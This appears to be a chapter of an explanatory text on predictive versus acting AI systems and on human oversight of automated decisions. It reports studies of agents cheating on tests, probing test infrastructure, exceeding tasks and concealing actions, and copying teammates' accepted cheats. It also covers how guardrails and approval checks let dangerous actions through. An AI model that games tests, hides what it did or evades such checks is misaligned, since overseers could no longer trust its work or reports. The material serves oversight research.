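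None of these tests shows that reinforcement learning caused the cheating, because they measure finished models with several kinds of training. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 that provides some evidence for a link. In that research, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. Outside such tests, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and concealed something. The catalogue omits the number of tasks agents completed without incident, so we can't calculate a rate from it.

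### Where people can make corrections

The news app's staff have more to adjust, and more to get wrong, if they use the system trained to act.

| What they can change | Automated predictor | System trained to act |
|---|---|---|
| What training counts as success | Labels: count an open only if she reads for ten seconds | Reward: subtract points if she turns off notifications |
| What the system tries out | Nothing, if it learns only from stored records | Exploration: limit trial messages to users who agreed to them |
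| When a score leads to a message | Threshold: raise it from 0.1 to 0.2 | Threshold: raise it, though later training may adapt |
| What the software can carry out | Interface: at most two messages a day | Permitted actions: the same cap, and no alerts that can't be dismissed |

Staff can estimate the effect of raising the predictor's threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 by counting yesterday's scores in that range, because every message with such a score would stop. The asthma error takes more work to fix. Better labels would not have helped, because the outcomes were already correct, but the hospital could add data on treatment or stop using the score to reduce care.

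The effect of a new reward is harder to foresee. If the app subtracts 5 points for each opt-out, the break-even click probability in the earlier example rises from 0.2 to 0.02 × (10 + 5) = 0.3. This calculation is possible only because the example has two actions and one known risk. A real policy may learn to avoid the penalty in another way, such as making the opt-out button harder to find, if its permitted actions include that. Before a new policy is deployed, Facebook's platform estimates its performance from old logs. According to Gauci and colleagues, the estimates for one real dataset were about 1.5 to 1.8 times the old system's total reward. These estimates cover only the rewards that the developers chose to record.

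People can also try to control a language-model agent with written instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks with and without orders not to cheat. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under some prompts, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. A closed network would have prevented the web searches regardless of the prompt.

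Catching one agent's cheating may not stop its teammates from cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents, many of which could see their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Among those that saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. A person who rejects a cheat should therefore also remove it from the team's shared record.

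### Systems that fit neither description neatly

The simplest borderline case is the contextual bandit, a system that chooses one action, observes the reward and moves on. Gauci and colleagues describe it as reinforcement learning with a single step. Suppose the app's bandit earns 1 point for a click and loses 0.1 for each message it sends. At a click probability of 0.12, sending earns 0.02 on average, so it sends. It holds back any message with a click probability below 0.1, just like the predictor with a threshold. The bandit learns by trying actions on people, but its reward doesn't account for what they do afterward.

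A predictor can also learn from the results of its own use. If the app retrains its click model every night on the notifications it sent, messages that scored below 0.1 never appear in the new data, so the app can't discover that some of those scores were too low. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that one can describe this feedback in terms of reinforcement learning. Deploying a model is then the action, and its average error sets the reward. Ordinary retraining still treats each night's data as fixed and doesn't look for the model whose deployment would produce the data that is easiest to predict.

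Choosing between models can reintroduce that search. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. Such a shift can be desirable, as with the tutoring that keeps predicted dropouts in school. They are concerned about steering, in which a system scores better by changing people when its developers only wanted better predictions.

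Krueger and colleagues built a small test of whether a predictor learns to influence what it predicts. A model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging 0, so predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected error in the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and reduces it by 1 in the next. Ordinary training didn't produce this strategy, because each update improved only the current predictions.

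The researchers then trained many models side by side, and at intervals replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Models that happened to predict above 0.5 had lower errors over the interval, so they were copied. With large groups, this often produced models that used the trick, although the measure of error had not changed. In a simulated news service, the same selection method raised accuracy faster and changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers had programmed the simulated readers to be influenced by what they saw, so the experiment shows that selection can exploit such influence but doesn't measure how strong it is in real readers.

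Training a system only on immediate rewards doesn't guarantee that it will ignore later ones either. In another test, Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 for a reinforcement-learning method and gave it a choice between a reward now and a larger one in the next round. In three of five runs, it chose the later reward 80–90% of the time. Its current action was usually the same as its previous one, so the benefit of the previous action looked like a benefit of the current one. Moving the models between separate copies of the environment largely solved the problem in both small tests, because each model moved on before its own actions could affect its later rewards, but it didn't work well in the simulated news service.

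The result matters even for companies that never use reinforcement learning. Suppose the company behind the app trains ten click models and keeps the one whose users visit most over 30 days. Each model learned only to predict clicks, but the one it keeps may have mistakes that happen to encourage compulsive checking. Choosing once among ten models shapes a system far less than training that adjusts millions of parameters, but repeating the choice for years could have a similar effect. Twitter's staff also chose their old thresholds using experiments that measured daily use, so even that system was partly selected for its effect on later behavior.

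Large language models can be trained both to predict and to act, using the same set of parameters. In the first stage, training raises the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token in existing text. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks with tools, for example by writing and running code. A checker scores each attempt, and training makes the tokens from successful attempts more likely.

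Reinforcement learning keeps the format of a text predictor's output but changes what the probabilities mean. Suppose that in human-written records, programmers respond to a failed test by editing the test 1% of the time. A good text predictor gives that continuation a probability of about 1%. If edited tests pass the checker, reinforcement learning may raise the probability to 30%. The new figure reflects what earned reward rather than how often programmers edit tests. Correcting it requires fixing the checker or protecting the test files.

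### Are systems that only predict safer?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that safety researchers had neglected the difference between tools and agents. In his account, both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, but a tool then shows the user that action, while an agent takes it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it, and the software gains nothing by tricking her.

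This describes a route planner well, but the protection comes from the last step, which can be as easy to change as the step that saves drafts in the Gmail template. Karnofsky's argument also depends on the user being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, disputed that second assumption in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). A driver can judge a suggested route because she knows what she wants from it and can see where it goes. If a far more capable planning system proposed a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people might be unable to check what the resulting protein would do. The system would also have to select which of the plan's many consequences to mention, and to select well it would need information about what people care about.

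The objection is convincing for plans that nobody can check, but weak for plans that are easy to check. For example, a computer can verify a long mathematical proof without anyone trusting the system that found it. The objection also doesn't show that a tool would try to mislead people. A tool that accidentally leaves out an important side effect can still cause a disaster, but people can guard against accidental omissions by asking more questions. That might not work against deliberate omissions.

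In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that people will build agents even if tools are safer, because waiting for human approval is slow and expensive. He also argued that agents will be more capable, because a system that chooses its own experiments and data can learn more.

Much of what has happened since supports Gwern's forecast. Card payments are too fast for human approval, and few published n8n workflows that led to an external action had a detected approval step. Facebook's notification policy improved when it began learning from its own actions. The benefit of acting isn't always large. Twitter's best long-term policy raised daily use by only 0.2%, and acting brings no benefit in tasks without a sequence to learn from. Gwern's argument is about what people will choose to build, so it isn't evidence that a tool would be unsafe if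 someone built one and used it as intended.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) by proposing a "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. Besides helping with research, it could act as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. This use partly answers Gwern, because it lets people keep using agents. In 2026, the group developed the proposal into the disinterested predictor described earlier.

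Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest one way skewed estimates could return despite that design. If developers repeatedly keep whichever version of the predictor leads to the best results in use, they reward downstream effects even though the training method does not. To avoid this, they would have to choose between versions by accuracy on data the predictor could not have influenced.

A guardrail also has to withstand repeated attempts. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes 1% of harmful actions, and an agent keeps trying different ones after each refusal. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So even an honest predictor could be a poor guardrail unless the surrounding software limits the number of attempts or stops the agent after the first refusal.

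The remaining objection is that a predictor in an action loop behaves like an agent anyway. In Twitter's notification policy, for example, a short program used a click prediction and an estimate of how users respond to earlier notifications to find the action with the highest long-term value. The result gave up likely clicks today for more clicks later, as a policy trained by reinforcement learning might. A language model can produce agent-like behavior more directly. If software prompts it to predict what a skilled agent would do next and then carries out the prediction, the system acts like the predicted agent and shares any tendency that agent has to cheat.

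So a system is not safe just because its model only predicts. The choice of training still matters, because the two designs leave people with different things to inspect. O'Brien and colleagues stored one threshold for each combination of user type and recent behavior, so Twitter's staff could read the whole policy and change a single entry. One of Facebook's networks, which selects what to send to page administrators, takes hundreds of features as input, so Facebook's staff could not write out its policy as a table that anyone could check.

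## Where can a person be placed in the process?

An employee at the bank can approve each refund before the chatbot's software pays it, stop a refund that is about to go out, check last week's refunds, or set a €50 limit in advance. Each position lets her prevent different mistakes.

### Necessary for the action, or able to stop it

Baum and Laux distinguish the two main roles by what would happen without the person. For example, a refund cannot go out unless the person in the loop acts, but it goes out by default if the person on the loop does nothing.

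A person on the loop can intervene by stopping a single refund, turning off the model, changing the screen her colleagues use, or changing how the department works. When she stops a refund, she becomes necessary for that one outcome. Baum and Laux also see value in watching without intervening, because an attentive person would have stopped the refund if it had been bad.

A person on the loop can oversee the system before, during or after its operation. Beforehand, she limits what the system may do and doesn't watch individual actions. During operation, she watches the system and can stop an action before it takes effect. Afterwards, she reads logs or audits a week of decisions, which is too late for those decisions but can improve later ones.

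A person can intervene "during operation" without acting quickly. Suppose the bank collects refunds all day and sends them at midnight unless an employee removes some. She can stop any of them at 11 p.m., so she is intervening during operation even if she looks only once. If the bank can't send the batch until she signs it, she is in the loop.

Every design choice limits a system, so Baum and Laux count a limit as human involvement only if it applies to a particular use of a running system and people can revise it after seeing the results. A refund cap that the bank reviews every month qualifies, but one that the software's maker fixed permanently doesn't.

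A driver can have several of these roles in the same car, so whether the car has a human in the loop depends on the function. In Baum and Laux's example, the car cannot change lanes until the driver confirms, so she is in the loop for lane changes. It reroutes around traffic by default, but she can override the route, so she is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to intervene, but if she can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law, she is on the loop in advance.

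### From "acts if approved" to "acts unless vetoed"

Engineers have long ranked these arrangements by how much they leave to the computer. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The first two columns of this table paraphrase a well-known version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

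| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Action |
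| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Action |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Action |

The 2000 version applies the scale separately to gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A fraud system could be at level 10 for gathering data and level 5 for blocking payments.

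Baum and Laux point out that moving from level 5 to level 6, though only one more small step toward automation on the scale, changes the person's role in kind, from in the loop to on the loop. This change also determines who bears the consequences when the person isn't paying attention.

Suppose the chatbot proposes 1,000 refunds of €400 each, and the employee never gets to 200 of them, of which 190 are owed and 10 are not. If refunds need her approval, 190 customers wait for money the bank owes them. If refunds go out unless she vetoes them, those customers get their money on time, but the bank pays €4,000 by mistake. Inattention therefore hurts the people the action would have helped when approval is required, and the people the action harms when she only has a veto. With a veto, the bank bears the harm from mistaken refunds, but customers would bear it if the chatbot proposed closing their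 accounts.

Under a veto, the bank is also less likely to notice that an employee is inattentive. Customers complain when a refund is held up awaiting approval, but they may not when they receive €400 by mistake. An approval records who gave it, but when a veto period expires, the record is the same whether or not the employee reviewed the refund. The bank would have to log separately whether she opened the case.

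This comparison applies to an employee who doesn't respond. If she approves everything without reading it, the mistaken refunds go out under either arrangement.

Evidence from medicine suggests that defaults can have large effects even when a person makes the final decision. Wang (2026), in *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*, studied two changes to the prescribing software in a Chinese hospital's outpatient departments. One pre-filled a conservative low dose, and the other moved the recommended ways of giving a drug to the top of a menu. Dose errors immediately fell by 39%, and errors in how to give the drug fell by 46%. Errors then trended upward, and Wang could not establish whether the effect was wearing off. The study had no comparison group, and it tested pre-filled choices rather than veto periods, so it supports the general point only indirectly.

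### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first-time acne prescriptions. The physician's place in the process changes as the pilot proceeds. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews decisions after the system makes them, and after that checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

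| Patients | The physician's position | What the check can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | In the loop | Any wrong prescription that the physician recognizes | Mistakes the physician misses |
| Up to the 500th | On the loop, afterwards | Continued use of a wrong treatment, and repeats of the mistake | Harm before the review |
| Later patients | On the loop, afterwards, for a sample | Recurring mistakes that show up in the sample | Most isolated mistakes |

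Accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews after the first 100 patients, followed by a weekly sample. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company as promising reviews "at least weekly", followed by a monthly 10% sample plus every case with a side effect or a handover to a clinician. Depending on which account is right, a patient prescribed the wrong cream might use it for a day or a week before anyone checks.

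A physician can keep a wrong prescription from reaching the patient only at the approval stage. According to the company's blog post, which ABC News quotes, two physicians review each prescription independently, so a mistake gets through only if both miss it. But if they see only the photos and answers the app collected, a patient who forgets to mention an allergy could mislead the software and both physicians.

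Reviewing every case afterwards protects patients reasonably well if the harm builds up slowly. A physician who finds after five days that a cream is unsuitable can tell the patient to stop using it, but the review comes too late to prevent an allergic reaction on the first night.

Sampling mainly detects patterns. If 10 of the 1,000 prescriptions a system issues in a month share the same fault, a 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). On average, nine of the ten fall outside the sample, and a physician sees those only if something else, such as a patient's report, draws attention to them. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients complete weekly check-ins and that the company refers those who aren't improving to a clinician.

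The system always works within limits set in advance. It treats only adults without severe acne, and it can choose only from preapproved treatment plans that use medicines applied to the skin. If the software enforces these limits, a bad prediction can lead to the wrong cream but not to an oral drug. People can also revise the limits, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows amendments to the safety protocol if all parties sign them.

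Utah also requires its clinical AI tools to stop and hand a case to a person in certain situations, such as when a patient's condition worsens or there is a mismatch in their records, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Patients can also ask for a person at any time. The automatic triggers work only if the software recognizes the situation, so they can fail for the same reasons as the prescriptions.

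### When may the physician step back?

In the Utah pilot, the company needs the state's written permission to move to the next stage, though state officials don't approve individual prescriptions. To advance, the company must also reach 95% agreement with physicians and have no serious adverse events.

Small samples limit what these targets can establish. If 1 in 100 patients suffered a serious adverse event, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 100. Among 500 patients, that chance falls below 1%, but a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of not appearing. The agreement target is more informative. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, the system would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 prescriptions. But agreement shows only that physicians would have accepted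 the prescription, and physicians can be wrong.

Utah set a higher target for Legion Health, whose AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement over 250 requests that physicians review before sending, then more than 99% over 1,000 that they review afterwards. Less agreement may be acceptable for acne, where a mistake is usually less serious and there may be more than one good treatment.

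A requirement based on an overall total can also be met with little testing of some categories. Doctronic, another company in the program, renews prescriptions for nearly 200 medications. Its pilot could originally leave the approval stage after 250 prescriptions in total, even if nearly all were for a few common drugs. Utah changed the rule to require 250 for each group of medications. About three months after launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

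The reviewer's independence also matters. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is one of the physicians overseeing the acne pilot, so he is checking a product that his company wants to expand. Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight for cases in which the person closest to the decisions isn't fully independent. One person watches individual decisions, another looks for patterns across them, and a third checks that the organization follows the rules. Utah has some of this structure. Companies file monthly reports, and the state says it verifies the key figures. The state's medical board has still raised concerns about supervision of the prescribing pilots, and officials have met with the board to discuss those concerns.

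### Choosing a position

The speed of a process restricts where a person can be placed in it. A person can stop an action only if she can notice the problem, decide what to do and respond before the harm happens. A driver can't do this during emergency braking, so people have to set the limits beforehand. A fraud analyst with 30 minutes to stop a Pix transfer can, but only if the alert doesn't stay in a queue until the time runs out.

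An approval step removes that time pressure by making the action wait. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much of the harm people could undo later. Suppose a reviewer would check every action either before or after it happens, would be equally good at both, and would never stop a correct one. Let

- q be the share of actions that are wrong,
- d be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches,
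- L be the loss from a wrong action,
- r be the share of that loss that can be recovered afterwards, and
- w be the cost of making one action wait.

Checking beforehand saves q × d × L per action, and checking afterwards saves q × d × r × L. Checking beforehand is therefore better when

q × d × (1 − r) × L > w

If 2% of the €400 refunds are wrong, the employee catches 90% of them, and the bank can recover half the money later, checking before payment rather than afterwards saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 400 = €3.60 per refund. The bank should check beforehand if the delay costs less than that. If it could recover 95% of the money, the saving would fall to €0.36, and checking afterwards would probably be better.

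Requiring a person's review before an action can add very little delay. *Prospective Medication Order Review in an Emergency Department Serving a Rural Population* (McCrory, 2026) examined what happened when a US hospital required a pharmacist to review orders for 101 medicines before use. The median time from order to verification rose from 3 to 4 minutes, and the median time until the patient received the medicine rose from 24 to 25 minutes. Patients did not stay significantly longer in the department. The requirement covered only non-urgent medicines, for which a minute matters little. The study measured delays but not how many errors the pharmacists caught, so it provides a value for w but not for d.

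When the stakes are high enough, the best choice may be to leave an action out of the automated system altogether. Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. So far it has kept controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients out of its prescribing pilots. A physician's approval might catch most mistakes in those cases, but the few that got through could be fatal.

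High volume makes it harder to review every action properly before approving it. If an analyst can investigate 40 cases a day, the bank needs 25 analysts to approve 1,000 refunds. With only five, each refund gets 2.4 minutes instead of 12, or the queue grows. The bank could instead require approval for only a few refunds. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, suggest involving a person when an action has a large financial or operational impact, when the model's confidence is low, or when a case is unlike those the system normally handles. The costs of each mistake determine where to set a confidence threshold, as in the three-band rule for payments.

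Cheng and Cheng also suggest that when reviewers repeatedly approve similar actions, this may show that the system can safely take them alone. That is reasonable if the reviewers were paying attention. If they were approving everything without reading it, the bank would rely on the same record to remove a check that had never worked. Before relying on the record, the bank should have someone else recheck a sample of the approved cases.

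Finally, the person needs information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. In the earlier invoice example, a reviewer who sees only the extracted figure of €125,000 has little reason to doubt it, while one who also has the original invoice can see the missing decimal point. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgment without the system. A radiologist can examine a mammogram herself and compare her reading with the software's output. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display cannot make the same comparison, because the display supplies part of what she sees.

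A reviewer's independence from the system can also fade over time. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its predictions shape their sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override the system but may miss the same patients the system misses. A hospital could guard against this by having clinicians assess some patients before seeing the system's alerts.

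### Is "the loop" a misleading picture?

*Humanwashing*, whose title is modeled on "greenwashing", argues that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety without describing what the person does. In robotics, sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can join that loop. A system that approves refunds or prescribes cream has no such loop, because its data come from many sources and its decisions don't routinely feed back into them. The paper also objects that the loop metaphor reduces questions such as what the person can see and when they can intervene to whether they are "in" or "out".

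In the Utah pilot, a physician can block any prescription for the 50th patient, while the 5,000th patient's prescription might never reach a physician. Bruce describes the prescriptions as being "under physician oversight", which is true for every patient but general enough to hide this important difference.

Baum and Laux agree that the spatial picture obscures more than it reveals. They keep the familiar terms but define them by cause and effect rather than by position in a loop. *Humanwashing* draws nearly the same distinction, between machines that act unless someone stops them and machines that act only when someone tells them to. The two papers disagree more about the words than about the distinction, and the causal definition is a good answer to the complaint that "in the loop" has no clear meaning.

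Baum and Laux's definition of "in the loop" doesn't answer the complaint about false reassurance. An employee who approves every refund request without reading it is in the loop by that definition, and a company could truthfully advertise that. Baum and Laux accept this, but the employee doesn't qualify as a "human overseer", a term they reserve for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and is in a position to do so, to substantially reduce its risks.

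*Humanwashing* recommends asking what effect the person is supposed to have and what evidence there is for it. The bank could report how many wrong refunds reached the employee and how many she stopped. It can't get the first number from her decisions alone, because she doesn't know which mistakes she missed. The bank would have to recheck a sample of the refunds she approved or slip some known mistakes into her queue.

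## How often do human reviewers stop a wrong action?

In two experiments published in August 2026, researchers planted wrong actions among an AI agent's requests. People stopped 14% of the wrong actions in one experiment and 60% in the other. The worry that people are poor at supervising machines predates these experiments by decades.

### Automation bias

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers who automate an industrial plant because they consider its operators unreliable still depend on those operators to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, and operators who seldom run the plant by hand lose the skill they would need in an emergency. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

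In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had only the instruments, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event more often than those without an aid, a mistake researchers call an omission error. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many made a commission error by following it even though the instruments contradicted it. Both errors come from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation with too little checking.

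Experienced professionals make these errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
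|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In a smaller study of omission errors, ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The AI in both studies made far more mistakes than products in clinical use do, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a real clinic.

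Knowing about the risk may not be enough to avoid it. Sánchez reviews a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. Those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately, though the training may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

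Some recent evidence also supports Bainbridge's point about lost skill. Four Polish centers introduced AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

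### Sepsis alerts that staff could not check

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. Wong and colleagues did so in 2021, using records of about 38,000 hospital stays. The model produced alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, as Liu and colleagues report. Only 12% of its alerts were correct.

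The doctors and nurses who received these alerts could not easily tell how bad the model was. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a model's performance across a whole population. A missed case is even harder to notice because it produces no alert to disagree with.

At other hospitals, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

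The new version still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for the same patient, but this doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. The threshold also ranged from a score of 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or miss most cases. In August 2025, 95 organizations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first.

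### One dangerous command among many requests

Coding agents also interrupt their users repeatedly. Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automatic check called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision.

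Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about permission requests. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic check.

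The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. A second reviewer is most useful when they notice things the first doesn't, but these testers caught just 5% of the commands that the check missed.

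Testers who had seen few requests refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, while those who had already answered 50 or more refused about 5%. This is consistent with approval fatigue, a decline in attention from answering many requests. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

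Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a change it wanted to make. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own files were at risk, so they might have been more careful on their own computers. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Still, the 75-point gap is too large for modest differences in motivation to explain.

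### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for that view because most requests are probably harmless, but the planted commands support it.

Suppose 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. One user refuses all five, along with 25 harmless requests that she doesn't want. Another refuses 30 at random and will usually approve all five dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests. A reviewer who refused only the five dangerous requests would approve 99.5%.

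Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task, which shows that they don't approve everything automatically. But users might reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so there is no reason to expect the same rejection rate for individual commands.

Users' settings are more revealing because they show that many users chose to be asked less often. By June 2026, 62% had at some point turned off permission requests or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with requests turned off.

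Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The check may not explain the whole difference, because users chose their own mode and people who use different modes may give Claude different work. Because all of these sessions had been flagged, the percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

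### How often the automatic check is wrong

The automatic check is itself a language model that compares each proposed action with the user's request and with rules about dangerous kinds of action. Like the bank's fraud model, it makes two kinds of mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, measured both on real actions from its employees' sessions.

| Version of the check | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 |
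|---|---|---|
| Fast first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| First stage, then slower reasoning about anything flagged | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic uses both stages. The second stage clears most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, which is consistent with the 11% of planted commands that the check missed in August.

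The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. People had already noticed all of them, so we can't tell from them whether the check is better than a person. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Users have an advantage over the check because they know what they meant, but this helps only if they read the request.

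A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. After repeated refusals, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic described the check as a large improvement for people who had turned off all approval requests but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. By late October, it was extending the check to most of its other Claude apps.

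### Everyday actions in plain language

Yan tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated AI assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

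One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| How the system decided | Unauthorized actions blocked | Requests per person | Average time per person |
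|---|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model screened the actions, and the person decided on the rest | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The person's standing rules applied | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The model's screening sent all seven unauthorized actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. These participants had fewer requests to answer than the first group and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but they didn't block more of the unauthorized actions. The six-point difference between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance.

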